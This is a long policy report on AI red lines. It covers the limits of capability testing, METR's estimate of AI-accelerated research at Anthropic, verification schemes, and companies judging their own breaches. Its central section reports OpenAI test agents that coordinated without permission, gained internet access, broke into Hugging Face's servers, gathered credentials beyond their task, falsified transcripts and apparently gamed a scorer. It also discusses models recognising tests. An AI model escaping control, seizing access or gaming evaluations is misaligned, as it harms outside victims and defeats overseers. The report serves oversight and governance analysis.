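A successful attempt shows that a system can do something under the test's conditions, but showing that it can't is much harder. Suppose evaluators ask a model to do a forbidden task 20 times and it fails every time. If the model's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. So 20 failures rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 14%.

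A model with a true success rate of 5% on a task would fail 20 independent attempts in a row about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). After release, people may try the same task far more often than the evaluators did, and in 100 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is about 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The evaluators and the company could therefore both report honestly that the model had never succeeded, and the first success could still come soon after release.

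Running more trials reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, evaluators need 299 trials without a success. Even a 1% success rate gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Each trial of a long task, such as a complex cyberattack, can take many hours. If evaluators find a single success, they also have to decide whether it was genuine or came from a mistake in the test.

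The calculation also assumes that real attempts resemble the tests. They may not, because users can give a model better tools, break a task into steps, or learn from failed attempts. The Fudan papers suggest that a model reported as unable to do something can do it when the setup changes.

A model may also respond differently when it recognises a test. METR's *Notes* describe work from November 2026 in which AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models are getting better at distinguishing the two kinds, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. That doesn't prove that they change their behaviour in response. But a model that can identify which tests look for misbehaviour could behave well on those and differently elsewhere, and more trials would then repeat the same misleading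 result.

The Beijing scientists wanted to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their systems *will not* cross the lines. Clean tests alone cannot show that, no matter how many are run. A regulator would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept, and a red line was supposed to avoid that kind of weighing.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The replication line also forbids systems that can improve themselves or create new systems of similar or greater ability. Companies hold most of the evidence on this part. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that no AI system can yet design and develop its successor entirely on its own.

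The amount of code produced is a poor measure of the speed of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that the new code was as good as the old and tried several standard economic models. With every model, he estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. Staff surveys are also unreliable. METR (2026) objected to Anthropic's use of one in its February 2026 risk report because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

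METR then got a much closer look at Anthropic, spending eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining its internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

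METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of that index, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4.

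The cause is even harder to measure than the speed. METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors probably contributed to the early acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's stated aim, a sensible one, was to keep rivals from using its secrets to speed up their own work. But the redactions leave readers with METR's conclusion and only part of the argument. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have ended the dispute.

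Even the public benchmark data depends on what Anthropic chooses to reveal. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models rules out that reading. A regulator who tested only products on the market would have missed the acceleration or found it months late.

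A company can also describe the same estimate differently in public and in private. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

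A judge would also have to choose what to measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for individual researchers. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If growth in computing power supplied a third to a half of the old pace and has not changed, algorithms must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

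Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives the two equal weight, so the pace of progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast without more computing power, the company needs the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally, but such reports are so unreliable that the agreement is only weak support for the estimate.

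So someone could describe one company's situation as a gain of 1.4, 1.9, 8 or 10 times, depending on whether they count benchmark progress across the industry, benchmark progress at Anthropic, lines of code or researchers' labour. The Beijing line doesn't specify a multiple. In early November 2026 Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for accelerated progress, and Cotra thinks it already had. But the Beijing line concerns human approval and assistance, not speed. People at Anthropic still approve the research and take part in it, so on the most natural reading its systems haven't crossed the line. That could remain true even if human involvement shrank from most of the work to a few decisions a week.

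### When a precise line misses the risk

Some of the people who build AI systems doubt that writing the line more precisely would solve this problem. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was divided over whether red lines were a good way to deal with it.

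A forecasting researcher in the study said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A rule against "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger, but nobody knows exactly how to measure it. A rule against scoring above 80% on some benchmark is easy to apply, but a system that scored higher could be harmless and one that scored lower could be dangerous. Once the score had legal consequences, a developer would also have a reason to keep its system just under the limit.

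One interview participant suggested watching for the point at which AI makes researchers ten times as productive, as a possible milestone. Cotra estimates that Anthropic may have reached it about a year later, but the estimate depends on an assumption about how labour and computing power combine, and another reasonable assumption would move the date. Putting a number in the rule doesn't help much if people need a disputed model to work out whether it has been reached.

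Participants also worried that a line could be drawn too early and hold back useful work, or too late to be of use when people needed it. One called verification "a nightmare", and some said that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

Almost all the participants favoured transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed lines. They suggested requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research and to give outsiders a better view of models used only internally. The second proposal matters because 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to keep their most capable research systems increasingly to themselves.

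The study records informed opinion at one moment and can't show what the whole field thinks. The researchers invited 182 people, recruited some participants through personal connections, and had one person identify the themes. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured. Still, the complaint about precise lines doesn't depend on how many people share it, and METR's difficulty settling on one number a year later supports it.

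Transparency would not remove the need for a ruling either. METR had far more access than most proposals would give a regulator, and it still ended with a range and a set of judgements. Better information would help whoever has to decide what level of automation is too much.

### What outsiders could verify

Researchers who work on verification mostly start from a rule that is already precise. The United Nations (2025) notes in a brief that the EU, the US and China already have laws or initiatives that make developers report on their systems' abilities, but says this self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks.

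Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer's declarations are true, for example that it trained a model on the data it declared and that the model produced the reported test results. They also have to confirm that there are no undeclared activities, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Without both checks, a developer could easily cheat by submitting a harmless model for testing and running a different one, or by reporting everything in one data centre honestly and doing the forbidden work in another.

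Compliance with the replication line is much harder to prove than a breach. One unauthorised copy is enough to prove a breach, but proving that there are none means accounting for every computer that could hold one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats this asymmetric burden of proof as one of the main challenges, along with the conflict between transparency and security, which arises because an inspector with full access could also steal what they inspect.

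Cryptography may ease that conflict. Lawfare describes techniques that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that it used the right program and data, while revealing only the result. For a red line, an American company could use these techniques to prove to Chinese inspectors that a particular model had scored below an agreed limit on a dangerous-capability test, without giving them the model.

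In November 2026, researchers from China and the West set out three complementary approaches to checking claims about AI, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026). They say that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with authorities and industry. The table sorts the main techniques in the verification literature roughly under these three headings and gives the readiness of each, drawn largely from Baker and colleagues.

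| Approach | Typical techniques | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Audits, staff interviews, protected whistleblowers, national intelligence | Usable soonest, with little new technology | Depends on people's honesty and on how many of them know about a violation |
| Proof-based | Cryptographic proofs; re-running a sample of declared work to check that it gives the same result | The basic cryptography is decades old; its use on large AI workloads is still immature | Covers only the work that someone has declared or recorded |
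| Infrastructure-based | Security features in AI chips, devices that record traffic between chips, power sensors | Some chip features are already common; most of the system still needs design, manufacture and testing | A determined state could probably get round today's versions |

The approaches work best together. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the data passing between chips, so that a developer commits to a record before it knows which parts inspectors will check. Inspectors then examine random samples on computers with no connection to the outside world. The record could tie each piece of a model's work to a particular chip and time. The design keeps cryptographic proofs as a backup, "if and when they mature". *Verification for International AI Governance* also describes a scheme of this general kind as workable, with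 special hardware in data centres and a separate facility that both sides trust. It describes verification as much less promising for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where states would resist detailed inspection.

This would help more with some red lines than with others. Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, because inspectors can find those without intruding on everyone else. Training a frontier model falls within that limit, so verification could help establish who had built a system with a forbidden ability. But running a copy falls outside it, since the models in the first Fudan paper can each run on a single server, and inspectors who watch only the largest data centres would not see them.

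Rules that have to be verified also tend to target whatever is easiest to measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case before dangerous development goes ahead. But it works with limits on the computing power used in training instead, because the science behind safety cases is still too undeveloped. This is the drift that the forecasting researcher complained about, since computing power is much easier to measure than danger. Baker and colleagues accept the same limitation. Inspectors may be able to confirm that a model scored below some limit, but showing that the limit addresses the risk takes a separate analysis.

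Engineers are also waiting for the people who write the rules to decide what needs checking. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, explains that some tools can check many claims while others suit only one, and asks companies and governments which claims matter most. Governments can't answer in detail until they have agreed on the lines.

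A developer's refusal to let inspectors in would be fairly easy to recognise under any of these schemes, because nobody would have to measure what its model can do. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself, or let inspectors presume from it that the developer had something to hide. Anti-doping rules in sport similarly count three missed drug tests in a year as an offence. For AI, such a rule would work only if developers had first accepted a duty to cooperate, and if someone other than the developer could decide whether an objection to an inspection was reasonable.

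## Who investigated and who decided when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within days, OpenAI accepted that the agents were its own, which largely settled who was behind the attack. Outside researchers then studied the attack, and authorities in the United States and Europe opened inquiries, but none of them had the job of deciding whether the agents had crossed a red line.

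### From the first signs to disclosure

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 27 June entry comes from Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents, though OpenAI intended them to work separately |
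| 26 May | An agent gains internet access that OpenAI did not intend |
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes unauthorised messages and internet access |
| 27 June | Another team, following up an automated alert, finds more evidence |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents cause an outage; it makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
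| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI therefore had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. It says the people who handled the July outage did not know how significant the earlier messages were. The company already had software that monitored agents' reasoning in other settings, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

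Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and reported it before knowing who was behind it. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, says Hugging Face went to the local police, but state officials wrote in a later letter that it went to the FBI. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI noticed the attack only after the FBI had heard about it. OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July led it to notice the attack. Both accounts can be true, since the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

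Hugging Face could raise the alarm because it was the victim. If a model had acquired a forbidden ability inside its developer's own network, there might have been no victim to notice. OpenAI could also choose whether to disclose the incident publicly, because US law did not require it to (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

### Three researchers and six days

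On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went back twice to examine more data, for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

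OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the first signs in May and the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had hidden their conduct or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

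Several questions that a tribunal would probably ask were out of scope:

- how far the agents had compromised the systems they entered
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators had no direct access to the company's records, so they had to ask for data. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen to include the agents that had used the main message board. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding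 of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during this visit. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, it would have relied on much less complete evidence.

Three people could not read all this material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The model made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had lied to them, but they thought they could not have done the work in the time available without it.

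These problems affect some findings more than others. The evidence that hundreds of agents took part is strong, because the investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The evidence about motives is weaker, because it depends more on excerpts and summaries that Sol produced. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments.

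The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of Sol, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted, and they marked a deletion about how the main model was trained and used.

### How much credit OpenAI deserves

OpenAI published its own 37-page technical report on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's findings. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", called it a "warning shot" and acknowledged the signs its staff had missed. Booth had reported in July that the agents obtained information that helped them score higher on the test, but by late August OpenAI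 had concluded that the attack did not improve their scores at all.

The account is unusually candid for a company facing possible legal action. Jackson and Ford agree that OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outsiders, and they describe the three investigators as among the most respected people in their field. They object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent", but Cotra also said nobody should have to rely on companies volunteering to do this. One commenter on the report on the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

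OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that one of them confirmed they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". That may be accurate, but the firings give the company's next contact a strong reason to share less with evaluators.

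### What the authorities did

The attorneys general of 15 US states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they told the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking. They wrote that the tests should not resume until OpenAI showed that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way". This puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the Beijing scientists had proposed. But the letter was not a court order. The attorneys general took their facts from published accounts and said only that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law.

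Several states then used their power to compel evidence. Alabama issued the first subpoena, on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026). California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable" and that his office would determine whether that applied in this case. OpenAI's binding agreement with California, from its 2025 restructuring, also requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

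In early November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware, which had approved the same restructuring, had also served a subpoena. Duball mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, was likely to escalate a probe into OpenAI and other developers.

The European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The companies had voluntarily handed over documents. The Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission was still questioning the companies in late November (Uuk, *The EU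 AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

The AI Office may not have authority over the most important part of the case. Lawyers told reporters that the EU's AI Act exempts research, which could include testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the relevant duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the main model in the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI still had to report the incident. OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, which avoided a direct dispute over whether it had to.

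International bodies had less to offer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that lists the attack as an AI incident. But the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) has an AI-generated summary and a notice that its contents are not the official view of the OECD or its members. The UN's scientific panel on AI can assess evidence for governments but has no power to rule on a company's conduct.

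### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI itself took the steps that most directly restricted its models. It quarantined the main model's weights and delayed some training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on the latest models it planned to release. When it published its findings on 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. By the end of September it had also notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models.

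A separate event, in which a research model gained limited internet access, led to a second pause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

These decisions were costly, and OpenAI could make them much faster than a court could. But OpenAI also decided what had to change before work resumed. The attorneys general had wanted OpenAI to prove that its tests were safe, but they had not said who would judge the proof.

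### Did the agents cross the Beijing lines?

There is a good case that OpenAI's agents crossed the Beijing line on autonomous cyberattacks. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* quotes the line as covering attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". OpenAI accepts that no human directed the dangerous actions. The agents gained administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers, along with passwords and keys for its databases and cloud services. The line concerns what a system is able to do, and an attacker with that access could do a company serious damage.

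The argument against calling this a red-line breach is that people had set the agents a hacking task with some safeguards turned off, and that the known harm was limited. The agents obtained some private data but, according to the OECD's summary, stole no customer data. If crossing the line requires an attack that causes serious losses, the published evidence doesn't show one.

The objection about autonomy is the weaker of the two, because the agents' instructions were to use one specified flaw in a test program, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The objection about harm is harder to answer because the outside investigators had agreed not to examine how far the security breach went.

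A judge would also have to decide what counts as the system. Hundreds of agents together did things that one agent probably could not have done alone, and some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. If governments had applied the Oxford termination rule to both models, they would have had to shut down GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product that the investigators were still using in August.

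The red line on power seeking depends on the word "unduly", so a judge would not need to estimate losses. The agents took control of servers at Hugging Face and later of a research cluster at OpenAI, without permission from either company. OpenAI reports that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords for the group. Some also recognised that the attack was probably outside their assignment but continued with it.

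On the other reading, the agents were only trying to pass a test. "It's not gone rogue", the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. In his view, the agent cheated to do what it had been asked to do. Wijk and colleagues similarly found that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. If power seeking means wanting power for its own sake, the agents probably did not cross a red line against it.

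The first reading fits the words better, since the line restricts actions and doesn't mention motives. The agents also took far more access than their task required. The evidence for an innocent motive is uncertain, because Sol tended to accept other agents' explanations. But a reasonable judge could decide that "unduly" excludes access gained as a by-product of cheating on a test.

No one had the authority to choose between these readings. METR and Redwood had agreed only to answer questions about the agents' behaviour. Bonta could decide that OpenAI had broken California law, and the Commission could decide that it had broken the AI Act, but neither decision would settle what the Beijing scientists meant by "unduly" or "serious".

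OpenAI's own safety framework made OpenAI the judge of whether a model had reached its "critical" threshold for cyber capability. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that several safety experts thought the models had reached it, though one of them conceded that the wording left room for dispute. When asked whether the models had met the standard, OpenAI said only that it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report.

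## Do AI companies judge their own breaches?

OpenAI was the judge of its own models after the Hugging Face attack, which is normal for an AI company. The UK and South Korean governments helped to make it normal. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from the US, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that the two governments had secured (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

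Under the terms, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a safety framework naming the thresholds at which it considered a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, and explaining how it would keep its models from passing them. It would not develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold.

Taken literally, that last promise is close to a red line, because it has no exception for models that are useful or profitable. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached one and whether its safeguards are good enough. The commitments gave nobody else the power to rule that a company had broken them.

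### Who decides inside the company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, leaves the decision to the chief executive and a designated employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months and collect feedback on it. The chief executive and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. The officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear and is one of the people who receive staff complaints that the company has broken it.

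Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Both must approve it in advance only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for a review when the August 2026 risk report came out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's stock market prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

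The chief executive and the officer, who apply the policy's thresholds, also propose changes to the policy, including to those thresholds. The board approves the changes after consulting the Trust. About once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but the review excludes "substantive outcomes". The firm could therefore confirm that every required meeting took place without considering whether the decision was right.

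Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a model with a "high" capability before deploying it, and for a "critical" capability this duty begins during development. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but must announce the change.

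OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026 and covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law. OpenAI (2026) said the older document was still the foundation of its approach. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that executives such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel can propose updates to the newer framework, and that OpenAI reviews it at least once a year.

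After the July incident, OpenAI conceded in August that its safety rules were out of date and began rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). At the time, outsiders were still asking whether its models had broken the existing rules. In November OpenAI introduced safety cases, which the Venice scientists had also called for, and began to require a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. A safety case gives reviewers a specific argument to reject, but this helps only if they can stop the launch when they reject it.

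Google DeepMind's framework is similar. It sets "critical capability levels", and in the February 2025 version internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council approve the response when a model comes close to one. The company also said it would aim to inform governments if a model reached a level and posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, but it would do so only after making that judgment itself.

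Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use the vocabulary of the declarations in their framework, published in July 2025. Yellow lines serve as early warnings, and red lines mark intolerable risk. The framework calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment when a model crosses a yellow line, and for suspending development or deployment when it crosses a red line. The laboratory then tested recent frontier models and reported that some were in the yellow zone and none had crossed a red line. Some of those models came from other developers, so the laboratory was not judging only its own work. But those developers had never agreed to act on the laboratory's findings, and an adverse finding would not have bound anyone.

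### Commitments that companies have withdrawn

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, so its retreats are easier to trace than those of companies that explain less. The table lists revisions that loosened or removed a commitment.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stricter safeguards, only further evaluation and preparation | At the levels first set, the ability did not justify those safeguards |
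| October 2024 | The interval between full evaluations grows from three months to six | The shorter cycle led to rushed work |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for each safety level one level in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | The main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and weapons misuse would more likely come from users who got round its safeguards |
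| February 2026 | Anthropic no longer commits to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever its rivals do | If careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace |
| July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance | Some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |

The first change concerns almost the same ability as the Beijing line on replication, and Anthropic made it seven months after the Beijing meeting.

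The second shows how a company can rule on its own violation. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline, along with several other shortfalls from the policy's first year. It judged that all of them posed minimal risk, and the new policy extended the deadline. The three-day delay probably did no harm, but the same organisation found the lapse, excused it and changed the rule.

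The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, in which case it must match them.

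Neither condition would hold in a close race against a careless rival, which is the case Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in that case. The Seoul promise had no exception for competition, so a critic could argue that the rewrite broke it. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text leaves each company to define intolerable risk, and no one has the authority to settle the argument.

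Other revisions added checks on Anthropic. The Trust gained its power over outside reviews in April 2026, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose when it redacts a public risk report.

### Anthropic rules on itself, November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the company can "observe or expect" a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Capabilities would have to improve twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models.

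Doubling means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a developer would have to achieve an 81-fold gain in a single year, not an 18-fold one. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce still greater acceleration.

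Anthropic had found this threshold hard to apply for some time. On 10 February 2026 it ruled that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but admitted that reaching this conclusion required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its ruling did not require one. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

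On 8 July, Anthropic changed the wording again to specify that the threshold would not be met if progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to catch the start of a process in which AI improvements speed up further improvements. But the change also ruled out one way of meeting the threshold, and METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it by 15 July, a week after the change. METR's disagreement with the company was narrow. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

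Anthropic gave its ruling in a series of documents for investors. In the prospectus of 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it might soon meet the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 9 November, in the technical document released with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, but called the judgement uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

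The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. It is harder to tell whether METR changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic told investors that the threshold might be imminent before METR published, but METR had been studying the company since August and could have influenced it before then.

Ruling on expectations avoids the delay of waiting for benchmarks, which record research that has already happened. OpenAI had taken a similar precaution in December 2025, when it said it was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*). But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

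The ruling is also hard to interpret because it appeared in a prospectus. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) notes that sceptics regard prospectuses as partly promotional, and a company selling shares may gain from telling investors that its research is about to speed up. But companies can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a stronger legal reason to be accurate there than in a blog post.

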